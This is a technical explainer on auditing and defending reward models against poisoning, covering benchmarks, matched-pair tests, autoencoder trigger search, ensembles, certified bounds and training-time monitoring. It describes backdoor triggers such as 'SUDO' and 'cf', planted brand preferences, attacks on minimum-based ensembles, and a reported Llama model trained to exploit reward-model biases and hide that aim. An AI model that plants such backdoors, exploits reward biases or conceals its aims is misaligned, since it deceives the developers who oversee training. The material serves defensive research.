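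RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and were absent from earlier tests. The six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The highest score in the published results is 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

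Several other benchmarks are also in use. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors and is unaffected by differences in style, and RMB covers 49 kinds of everyday use. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports that RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts and RMB has 25,845 test items. JudgeBench, described in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), has 620 pairs of responses written by two leading models of 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark with 18,593 prompts and checked it against the results of RLHF training. Newer benchmarks cover narrower tasks, such as judging long answers in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), research reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) and individual users' preferences in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026).

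How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how the model is used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. In PPO training with 17 reward models, those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and how much it improved the policy. Accuracy on the prompts used in training was much more closely linked to that improvement.

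Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the finished model. This also protects against tampered weights, but not against poisoned comparisons in the dataset the recipe uses.

### Why a planted preference hardly moves the score

Suppose that a benchmark has 3,000 pairs, and that in three of them exactly one response names the planted brand. Even if the corruption reverses the reward model's choice in all three, accuracy changes by only 3/3,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary by chance with a different set of similar questions, is at 80% accuracy

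√(0.8 × 0.2 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0073,

or about 0.7 points. The effect of the corruption is a seventh of that. To lower the score by two standard errors, it would have to turn about 44 right choices into wrong ones.

RewardBench 2 gives each of its six parts equal weight, so a prompt counts for more in a small part than in a large one. Three reversed prompts among the 102 with several good answers could move the total by half a point. But equal weighting also increases the standard error of the total, to roughly 1.1 points if accuracy is about 80% in every part.

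A backdoor trigger doesn't change a reward model's benchmark score if it appears in none of the benchmark's prompts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that the reward model Rando and Tramèr had poisoned at 10% scored 41.8% on RewardBench 2. Beaver-7B, an unpoisoned reward model trained for safety, scored 27.8%, so anyone choosing between the two by benchmark score would have picked the poisoned one.

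A planted preference could even raise a reward model's benchmark score. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for surface features that separate right from wrong responses in RewardBench 2. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal was an almost perfect sign of the right answer, with an odds ratio of 161. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to refuse harmless requests could plant a bonus for apologies, and the reward model might then score higher on that part.

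### Listing traits and matching responses

An auditor can start by listing traits somebody might pay to promote. Obvious candidates are mentions of large advertisers and their rivals, politicians, and disputed causes, as well as longer answers and each kind of harmful content the developer wants the policy to refuse. Someone with access to the training comparisons can add brands and phrases that appear much more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse.

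Software can also suggest biases to test for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) gave a language model sampled responses with their rewards and had it propose traits that high-scoring responses shared. After several rounds of refinement, they tested 17 candidate traits on new prompts, using the Skywork reward model that leads RewardBench 2. For ten of the traits, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with the trait, while a strong language model acting as judge preferred responses without it. In a separate check, invented details about made-up events raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the responses with those details only 16% of the time.

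Such tools are better at finding stylistic biases than planted preferences for a brand. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six suspected biases, including padding and prestigious-sounding language, from 50 scored pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) starts from seven fixed attributes, such as length, formatting and confidence. A method that looks for patterns in sampled responses can't suggest a bias toward a brand that none of those responses mentions. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that the Skywork model gave higher scores to responses with triple spaces between words. They discovered this only because one sampled response happened to contain a typo, which led the search to odd typography.

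For each trait on the list, the auditor needs pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ in that trait alone. Comparing responses that have the trait with others that don't would also measure the effects of everything that tends to come with it. A brand name is easy to insert or remove by hand. For tone or length, the auditor usually needs a language model to rewrite the responses, and the model may change other things too.

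Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show that rewriting a text to change one trait can also change others, which distorts the measured effect on reward. They told GPT-4o to change only whether film reviews full of typos started with a vowel. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Their solution is to rewrite twice. The second rewrite restores the original trait, and the auditor compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites of this review had clean spelling and scored −5.6, so the measured effect of the vowel was correctly zero.

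The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and that the effect of these changes on the reward doesn't depend on the trait. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy use rewriters from three companies as a further safeguard. Rewriting costs little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

Some pairs should replace "Coca Cola" with a neutral phrase such as "a soft drink", because if the auditor only uses "Pepsi", any part of the planted bonus that has spread to Pepsi cancels out. The prompts should also resemble those the developer will use in training. The Skywork model, for example, favoured lists when users asked for a how-to guide, but not on a broad mix of prompts.

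Adding a trait can change the reward by a different amount than removing it. If the policy rarely shows a trait, the auditor should add it to responses that lack it, because training might reinforce that change.

### How many pairs the test needs

Let k be the reward uplift, averaged over the pairs, divided by the standard deviation of the score differences. For a test at the usual 5% significance level to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real uplift of this size, the auditor needs about

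n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / k²

pairs, preferably each from a different prompt. For an uplift of 0.2 standard deviations, this gives 7.84/0.04 = 196, or about 200 pairs.

Whether an uplift of that size matters depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. If the differences have a standard deviation of half a point, 0.2 standard deviations is 0.1 points of reward. At β = 0.1, this uplift would multiply the odds of the trait in the trained policy by 2.7. Detecting an uplift that only doubles the odds would take about 410 pairs. The auditor can therefore decide how large an increase in the odds is tolerable and calculate the sample size from that.

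Clean reward models also score many features higher, so a real uplift alone isn't evidence of tampering. The auditor should score the same pairs with an independently trained reward model. Because the two models' scales aren't comparable, the auditor first divides each model's uplift by the standard deviation of its score differences on ordinary pairs. An uplift that appears in only one model is more suspicious than one that appears in both. If the two models' differences are unrelated and equally variable, detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between them takes about 400 pairs, twice as many as detecting an uplift of that size in one model.

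Such a gap doesn't show which model is at fault. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics. The older DeBERTa model was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually preferred the right answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models instead gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length.

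Comparing two reward models also can't reveal a preference they share. For example, all five models preferred a wrong answer stated with confidence to the same wrong answer with a hedge. To find traits missing from the list, an auditor can read the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) also uses such pairs to compare models.

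Testing many traits produces false alarms. With 100 traits and a 5% significance level, a reward model with no real preferences would fail about five tests. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 tests, this raises the critical value in the formula from 1.96 to 3.48.

| Uplift, in standard deviations | Pairs for one trait | Pairs per trait when testing 100 |
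|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 208 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 467 |
| 0.1 | 784 | 1,867 |

Testing 100 traits for an uplift of 0.2 would take almost 47,000 pairs. It takes fewer pairs to screen every trait with 200 pairs and then retest, on new prompts, the traits that fail, correcting only for the number retested. However, a real uplift then has to be detected twice, so the auditor will miss more of them.

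Before trusting a clean result, the auditor should check that the test works, for instance by running it on a small reward model deliberately trained to favor a particular brand.

### Features inside the reward model

Auditors with access to the weights can also examine how a reward model computes a score. Each layer of the network represents every token in a response as a list of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom has one clear meaning, because the network represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list and spreads each concept over many of them.

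A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that can partly untangle the activations. It converts the list x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z. In one common version,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b are learned, and training makes the rebuilt list x̂ as close as possible to x. Since only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to stand for something recognisable, such as insults or requests for private data. These entries are called features. Nobody chooses their meanings in advance, so a person or a language model has to work them out from the texts in which each feature is most active.

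*SAFER* uses features to rank training comparisons. The researchers trained reward models from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety comparisons from two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features and selected the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated these for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They used these features to score each comparison by how much safer the chosen response looks than the rejected one.

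Swapping a label reverses the sign of this score, so a clear safety comparison that an attacker has flipped should drop to the bottom of the ranking. To test how much the top-ranked comparisons matter, the researchers flipped the labels on the top 0.5% and retrained. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench fell from 92.3% to 83.1% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 86.9% for the larger one, while accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. Flipping a random 0.5% did no clear damage. RewardBench would have revealed the damage in this case because a quarter of it is about safety.

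The evidence that the ranking works as a filter is weaker. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of the original comparisons raised safety accuracy to 94.2% and 96.5%, or about 14 and 12 more correct test pairs out of 740. The researchers tried five amounts, and 4% worked best. They did not report using the filter on data they had poisoned.

Some of the low-ranked comparisons are also legitimate. In one, which scored −1.39, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", and the preferred response gives writing advice while the rejected one refuses. Discarding many comparisons like this could leave a reward model that favours needless refusals.

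To use *SAFER*, a defender must know that the attack concerns safety and have enough trustworthy safety comparisons to identify the features. Finding comparisons that favour a brand would require different features. The researchers have not tested the method outside safety or on larger models.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, from May 2026, uses an autoencoder to look for the trigger. The researchers trained the autoencoder on activations from Rando and Tramèr's poisoned 7B reward model. For each pair of responses, they averaged the features over each response and took the absolute differences between the two sets of averages. They trained a small classifier on these differences to distinguish pairs that the trigger, "SUDO", had reversed from pairs without it. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on the raw activations.

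They also tried to disable the backdoor by finding the 200 features whose activity the trigger raised most and suppressing them whenever the reward model scored a response. The table shows the results on Anthropic's harmlessness data and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common falsehoods.

| | Harmlessness data | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices that the trigger reversed | 92.5% | 96.9% |
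| Classifier accuracy with autoencoder features | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Classifier accuracy with raw activations | 54.3% | 88.7% |
| Reversed pairs put right by suppressing features | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Reversed pairs put right by adjusting raw activations | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary pairs still correct after suppressing features | 95.6% | 94.0% |

Suppressing 200 random features corrected only 14% of the reversed harmlessness pairs, so most of the effect came from choosing the right features. The repair barely changed performance elsewhere, with the score on RewardBench 2 falling from 41.8% to 41.3%.

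A classifier with 93% accuracy would still raise many false alarms in use. Suppose it wrongly flags 7% of ordinary pairs, and 100 of 100,000 pairs contain the trigger. It would flag about 93 of those 100 and about 7,000 ordinary pairs, so only about one flagged pair in 75 would contain the trigger. However, the researchers also traced the suspicious features back to individual tokens, which identified the trigger. A word that recurs in flagged prompts would be a good candidate for a direct test.

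Both the classifier and the repair require knowing the trigger in advance, because the researchers used pairs with and without "SUDO" to train the classifier and to choose features for the repair. Someone who knows the trigger can already expose the backdoor by adding it to prompts, so the main gain is a repair that needs no retraining. The researchers also tested the classifier on unfamiliar variants of two other manipulations, using a Skywork model. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 83% on new wordings of added warnings and endorsements, and from 95% to 73% on paraphrases by a different language model. They did not test an unfamiliar trigger, and they leave detection without prior knowledge to future work.

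### What a clean result leaves open

An unknown trigger could escape every one of these tests. Searching for it by brute force is practical only if it is very short. A first screening of each candidate trigger on 20 pairs takes 40 scores and would usually reveal a backdoor that cuts accuracy from 74% to 28%. With LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, screening every one-token trigger would take about 1.3 million scores, and screening every two-token trigger would take about 41 billion. A trigger such as an angry tone can't be searched for exhaustively, because there is no complete list of wordings to try.

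The tests can also miss a bonus for a brand that nobody thought of, or a bonus that applies only to a subject absent from the test prompts. Even for a trait on the list, a clean result only limits how large the uplift could be. If 200 pairs show an average difference of zero, with a standard deviation of half a point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.07 points. At β = 0.1, an uplift of 0.07 points would double the odds of the trait. An auditor's report should therefore state which traits, triggers and prompts the tests covered and the largest uplift consistent with the results.

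Audits of language models can also miss hidden aims. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this aim. Simple tests of its outputs failed to uncover the aim. An autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases, but the researchers don't know whether finding that feature would have led an auditor to the aim. A reward model only returns scores, so it can't hide an aim in the same way, but whoever poisoned it can choose a trigger that auditors are unlikely to try.

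A clean result should reassure a developer more if the tests would catch a larger share of possible attacks. Suppose the developer initially sees a 5% chance that someone planted a bonus for a particular brand. If the test would detect such a bonus 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If the 5% instead covers every kind of poisoning, including hidden triggers, and all the tests together would catch 30% of such attacks, passing them all lowers the chance only to about 3.6%.

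## Combining reward models so that a corrupted one shows

Every test of a single reward model depends on somebody thinking of the right trait or trigger. A developer can reduce this dependence by scoring the same responses with several reward models, called an ensemble. If one model scores responses higher for mentioning a brand and the others don't, its scores on those responses will stand out even if nobody suspected the brand. The developer can also combine the scores so that the outlier has little influence on training.

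### Rules for combining the scores

The reward models' scores must be comparable before they are combined. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that each model's scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which makes the median and minimum across models meaningless. To fix this, the paper adds a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. With ready-made reward models, a developer can instead subtract each model's average score over several responses to the same prompt and divide by the usual spread of that model's scores.

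Suppose five members give a response normalised scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.0, and the last score would have been 1.0 without a planted bonus of three points. The bonus raises the mean by a fifth of its size, to 1.6. The median stays at 1.0 and the minimum at 0.9. The standard deviation rises to 1.2, about 19 times what it would be without the bonus.

Some rules lower the reward when the scores are spread out. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied the rule

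combined score = mean − λ · variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and λ sets the size of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead. The table applies each rule to the example, then to a case where the corrupted member takes three points away (a score of −2.0), and then to a case where all five members have the bonus.

| Rule | One member adds 3 points | One member takes away 3 points | All five add 3 points |
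|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | −2.0 | 3.9 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.9 | −0.3 | 4.0 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 0.4 | −0.8 | 3.9 |

If an ensemble uses the lowest score from its reward models, a single corrupted model can block any response by scoring it low. An attacker who wants a chatbot to stop recommending a rival product needs to corrupt only one model. Penalising disagreement between the models has a similar weakness, because the penalty lowers the response's score whichever model is wrong. The median resists both inflated and deflated scores as long as most of the models are clean.

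A variance penalty can also let small bonuses through. If one of k otherwise agreeing members adds a bonus d, the combined score changes by

d/k − λ · d²(k − 1)/k².

With five members and λ at 0.5, the value that worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, any bonus below 2.5 points raises the combined score. A one-point bonus raises it by 0.12, which more than triples the odds of the trait when β is 0.1.

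Even the median doesn't remove the bonus completely, because honest members never agree exactly. If the corrupted member always gives branded responses the highest score, the median of five is the third-lowest of the four honest scores. For normally distributed scores, that is on average 0.3 standard deviations above the honest mean. If the honest scores have a standard deviation of half a point, a bonus of about 0.15 points remains. At a β of 0.1, this would raise a trait from 1% of responses to about 4%. The 0.6 points that remain when using the mean would raise it to 80%.

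A developer can also average the members' weights instead of their scores. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, using different settings and data orders, and averaged the corresponding weights to get a single network. The members must share their pretraining, or the averaged network may not work. For a linear scorer, averaging weights gives the same result as averaging scores, so an uplift of 0.69 in one member of five becomes 0.14. The averaged network returns only one score, so a developer who wants to see where the members disagree has to keep them as separate models too.

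### Members trained on the same poison

No rule in the table helps when all the members give the bonus. They all score the branded response highly, so the spread stays small and the policy gets nearly the full three points. A developer should expect this after training five reward models on the same poisoned dataset. In the earlier brand example, 200 false comparisons and 400 clean ones produced an uplift of 0.69, and a different random seed would produce much the same value.

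Splitting the dataset at random doesn't help either. Each of five parts gets about 40 of the false comparisons and 80 of the clean ones, so the brand has 80 wins and 40 defeats in each part, and the learned bonus is again log(80/40), or 0.69. If no clean comparison mentions the brand, a model trained on one part does learn a smaller bonus, but the difference is modest. With the same penalty on large weights as before, the bonus is about 2.6 with 40 false comparisons, compared with 3.9 with all 200.

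The result is very different if the 200 false comparisons all came from one of five annotation vendors and the developer trains one member on each vendor's data. The dishonest vendor's data contains 240 wins and 40 defeats for the brand, so the member trained on it learns an uplift of log 6, or 1.79. The other four members train on equal numbers of wins and defeats and learn no uplift. Splitting by vendor makes the corrupted member worse, but its uplift doesn't affect the median, and its disagreement with the other members on branded responses points to the vendor responsible.

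A developer therefore has to guess where poison might come from before deciding how to split the data. Wu and colleagues' safety data came from a collection labelled by 70 people. If a developer divided those people at random into five groups of 14, four dishonest annotators would have a 79% chance of ending up in three or more groups, which would make the median unsafe. With nine groups, four dishonest annotators could never corrupt a majority, but each reward model would learn from only about eight people's labels.

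Public datasets include data from one another, so two collections with different names may contain the same false comparisons. A developer who splits by dataset should first remove duplicates across them.

Using different base models does little against false labels, because every base model can learn from them. It helps when the fault is in the base model, as with the values that reward models inherited from Llama and Gemma. It should also help against the altered images that Duan and colleagues designed for one encoder, because a reward model with a different encoder would probably extract different features from them.

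Splitting the data this way makes the reward models less accurate. Coste and colleagues gave every member of their ensemble the full dataset because reward models trained on less data performed worse. TriTrust-PBRL, a method Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues proposed in 2026, avoids the split by training one shared reward model and learning how far to trust each annotator. It targets annotators who systematically give wrong preferences. Someone who lies only about one brand would be harder to detect. Suppose an honest annotator agrees with the consensus 73% of the time, and so disagrees on about 270 of 1,000 labels, give or take 14. Reversing 20 labels about the brand would add only about nine disagreements.

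### What a guarantee would require

In image classification, splitting the training data can give a mathematical guarantee. The developer assigns each training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule, trains a classifier on each part, and takes a majority vote. A false example affects only the part it lands in, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then m false examples can't change the result as long as

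n₁ − n₂ > 2m.

The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker chooses the examples. It also covers random splits, which are useful when there are too few false examples to reach most of the parts.

The same argument works for a vote on which of two responses is better, but it is unlikely to help much in practice. Rando and Tramèr's smallest successful attack on a reward model used 212 false comparisons out of about 42,500. To rule out an attack of that size, a developer would need at least 425 reward models that all voted the same way. Each would have only about 100 comparisons to learn from, so many of them would do little better than chance, and unanimous votes would be rare.

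Counting dishonest annotators instead of false comparisons makes the guarantee more practical. With nine groups of annotators, a unanimous vote is safe against any four dishonest people, however many labels each falsified. But the developer must be sure who wrote each label, because an attacker with many accounts counts as many annotators. All the members must also start from a base model that the attacker couldn't influence.

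The policy learns from the size of the reward, so a guarantee about votes does not extend to it. Using the median score as the reward allows a rough bound on the effect of corruption. If at most m members are corrupt, the median of a fully clean ensemble would lie within m places of the observed median when the scores are sorted. For the scores 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, with one corrupt member, the clean median must lie between 1.0 and 1.1. If this range never extended more than 0.1 points from the observed median, corruption could change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most exp(0.2/β), which is 7.4 at a β of 0.1. In practice, clean members often differ by more than this, and the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful.

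Two other kinds of guarantee don't depend on voting. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies learning against an attacker who adapts the poison as training proceeds, and applies the method to a reward model for HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings. That reward model is a linear score on features from a pretrained BERT network, so it is much simpler than the reward models developers now use. It also learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between responses.

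*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) assumes that an attacker has corrupted a share ε of the comparisons, and looks for the reward that best explains the most consistent 1 − ε of them. The basic algorithm is for data that cover the possible features evenly, and a brand that appears only in the false comparisons breaks this condition. The method would also tend to keep those comparisons, for the same reason that removing high-loss comparisons works badly.

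### Experiments on accidental errors

The best-known ensemble experiments are about over-optimisation against accidental errors. Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five small reward models on identical data with different random seeds. In some runs they also mislabelled a random 25% of the comparisons.

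For best-of-N, every ensemble rule improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which optimises against the reward much harder than the 32 in Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, while a single reward model needed one of 0.2, which lowered the final quality considerably.

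These members could correct each other because random errors affect each training run somewhat differently. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy maximised their mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy had apparently been finding responses that only some members overrated. If all five had learned the same planted bonus for a trait, that trait could have become more common in the policy's responses without a similar rise in variance.

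Eisenstein and colleagues studied what makes ensemble members differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times for every task. The resulting reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. But when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time.

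Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also did better. In a summarisation task, responses chosen by the average score of five such models beat the starting policy's responses 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% when the five shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. No ensemble eliminated reward hacking, though. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the trained model's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length. The ensemble members had all learned to overrate the same features, so averaging their scores changed little.

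Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of several reward models to try to reduce the effect of noisy labels. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. They argue that each training run memorises different errors from the wrong labels, so averaging the weights weakens those errors and keeps what the runs have in common. They report that averaging the models' scores does not give this protection.

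That argument works against the defender when somebody has planted a consistent rule, such as "Prefer the branded response." All the runs would learn the rule, so averaging should preserve it. Montti, in *Search Engine Journal*, quotes Ramé and colleagues' caution that the method doesn't completely remove biases in the preference data.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, two reward models each review the comparisons that the other has selected for training. This improved the score on RewardBench by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, but the wrong labels were again noise. If both reward models had learned a brand preference from false comparisons, each would approve those comparisons when the other selected them.

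### Tests against deliberate poison

Coste, Eisenstein, Ramé and their colleagues did not plant a trigger or a brand in these experiments, so their results provide little evidence about poisoning. COBRA, a 2025 framework by Haider and colleagues, is designed for malicious feedback and bases the reward on a consensus. Like any consensus method, it works only if the malicious feedback stays in the minority. *SAFER* groups COBRA with filters that rely on simple rules or ensembles.

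Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, tested weight averaging against deliberate poisoning, but on judges, which are language models that write an assessment and then give a mark or pick a winner. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to mark responses from 1 to 5 and poisoned 10% of its training data, changing the label to 5 whenever a response contained the meaningless word "cf". On 80 test prompts, the poisoned judge gave responses with this trigger full marks 93.8% of the time, and their average mark rose from 1.5 to 4.9. With only 1% of the data poisoned, the judge still gave them full marks 81.2% of the time.

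The researchers then merged this judge with a second poisoned judge by averaging their weights equally. The merged judge never gave full marks to responses with the trigger, and its marks agreed with GPT-4o-mini's slightly more often than before the merge. The attack still succeeded 6.25% of the time when the judge was instead trained further on clean data, and 75% of the time when it was shown five worked examples in its prompt.

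Averaging the two poisoned models probably produced a clean one because they were trained for different tasks. One scored single responses and the other chose between two, so the trigger had to produce a different output in each, and averaging halved each of the changes that the poison had made to the weights. Two ordinary reward models trained on the same false comparisons would have learned the same bonus, which averaging would leave in place. Tong and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the merged judge.

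An attacker who expects averaging can prepare for it. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a backdoor built for merging still worked more than 87.5% of the time after the researchers averaged two or three language models. Averaging more models weakened the backdoor.

### Using disagreement as an alarm

A developer may learn more from an ensemble's disagreements than from its combined score, but most of the responses flagged for disagreement will be false alarms. Suppose that a corrupted reward model gives a planted bonus to 100 of 100,000 responses, and that a test based on the spread of the scores catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The test flags 90 affected responses and 999 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of the flags are right. Someone who reads a few dozen flagged responses could easily conclude that the ensemble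 is just noisy.

The developer should therefore count flags by trait or type of prompt before reading the flagged responses. If the 100 affected responses all name one brand, and 400 unaffected responses name it too, the alarm flags about 94 of the 500. Without poison, it would flag about five, give or take two. The brand would stand out even though most flags in the whole dataset are false.

The assumed 90% may be far too optimistic. Duan and colleagues searched for their poisoned image pairs by looking for unusual reward scores, and caught at most 8.6% while wrongly flagging 5% of clean pairs. They used one reward model's scores rather than disagreement between models, so an ensemble might do better. At their rates, only about one flag in 580 would be correct. Grouping by brand would barely help, since the 500 responses would have about 29 flags instead of the 25 expected by chance.

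Measuring disagreement within an ensemble separately for each type of prompt can reveal a member whose faults are limited to one subject. In *SAFER*'s most severe attack, flipping 5% of the labels cut a small reward model's accuracy on safety from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly. In an otherwise clean ensemble, such a model would disagree with the others mainly about safety, and an average over all prompts would hide much of that disagreement.

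Disagreements that poisoning didn't cause also cluster, especially on politics, taste and specialist subjects. To distinguish the two, the developer can check which reward model differs from the rest and in which direction. A model that scores one brand too high on unrelated prompts is worth testing directly with matched responses. If the outlier changes from one response to the next, hard prompts are a more likely explanation than poisoning.

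### Computing costs and minority views

Training and running five reward models takes about five times the memory and computing time of one. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three models to four but little from four to five. The number needed to defend against poisoning depends on how many models an attacker might corrupt, because the median score can withstand m corrupt models only if there are at least 2m + 1 in total.

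An ensemble takes less compute if its members share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one network and got about the same results as with three full reward models, after one pass through the training data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites evidence that LoRA, which gives each member its own small set of trainable weights inside a shared network, works better against reward hacking than separate scoring layers do. But if the shared part learns from all the comparisons, poison from one vendor can reach every member. A developer who wants to isolate vendors has to freeze the shared part and train each member's own weights on one vendor's data.

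An alarm can also work from a sample of the scores. A developer could train the policy with one reward model and run the other four on a random 1% of the responses, which would add only about 4% to the compute used for scoring. This would probably be enough to notice a common trait, though it could miss a rare trigger.

The harm to minority views is harder to reduce. Suppose that one of five groups of annotators gives replies in its own dialect two extra points, and the other groups don't care either way. The mean bonus is 0.4 points and the median is zero. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives −0.4, so training would discourage the dialect although no group dislikes it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that prioritizes labels with high consensus, which could have a similar effect on the views of a small group.

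The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the fifth group is dishonest or just different, but the annotation records may help. If the preference appears in the labels of many unconnected people, it is probably genuine, and the developer may want to keep it. If it comes from two accounts opened in the same week, the developer has good reason to remove their labels and retrain that member.

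## Watching the training run and checking the trained policy

A planted preference that all tests of the reward model miss can still show up during training, when it starts to affect the policy's responses. Developers usually plot the average reward, but it rises whether or not the reward model is corrupt, so they need other measurements to tell whether the responses are getting better or the policy has learned to produce something that the reward model overrates.

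### Five measurements to log

The most useful measurement comes from a trusted reward model trained on comparisons from a different source. It scores a sample of the policy's responses throughout the run, but its scores are not used in training. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of monitors for models that write code, explains that a monitor should stay out of the reward because optimising against it changes the behaviour it has to detect.

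The developer has to normalise the two reward models' scores before comparing them, as with an ensemble. Here the baseline for each prompt should be each reward model's average score for the reference model's responses, so that changes during the run stay visible. If the training reward rises by two standard deviations and the trusted score by only half of one, much of the gain is suspect. But a rare trait may produce hardly any gap. If mentioning a brand adds one point to a response's reward, and the share of responses that mention it grows from 1% to 20%, the average training reward rises by only 0.19 points.

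The table lists this gap and four other measurements. Each has an innocent explanation that the developer has to rule out.

| Measurement | What a poisoned reward would do | Innocent cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward compared with trusted reward | Widen the gap as the trait spreads | Ordinary over-optimisation, or a trusted model that judges new kinds of response badly |
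| KL from the reference model | Raise it slightly | Any successful learning |
| Response length | Raise it if the trait is length or needs extra words | Questions that need fuller answers |
| Rate of each watched trait | Raise it, perhaps suddenly | A trait that tends to occur in better responses |
| Covariance of trait and reward within a group | Make it positive before the trait has spread | Better responses that happen to have the trait, or an honest preference for it |

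The KL divergence is the weakest of the five. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little effect on the overall KL. A backdoor is even harder to see. If harmful answers go from 1% to 99.6% on the 0.5% of prompts that contain a trigger, the average KL may rise by only 0.02 nats. Logging the KL for each prompt would make such a jump easier to find.

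Response length is easy to log, but an increase doesn't always indicate poisoning. Wang and colleagues' poisoned policy gave answers 23 tokens longer than the clean policy's, a difference that training without poisoning could also have caused. The developer can check whether the trusted reward model also prefers the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

To measure how often a trait appears, the developer should give the same prompts to every saved version of the policy and to the reference model. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power takes about 2,300 responses from each model. Rare traits spread slowly at first and then quickly, so widely spaced checks could miss the rise until it is nearly complete.

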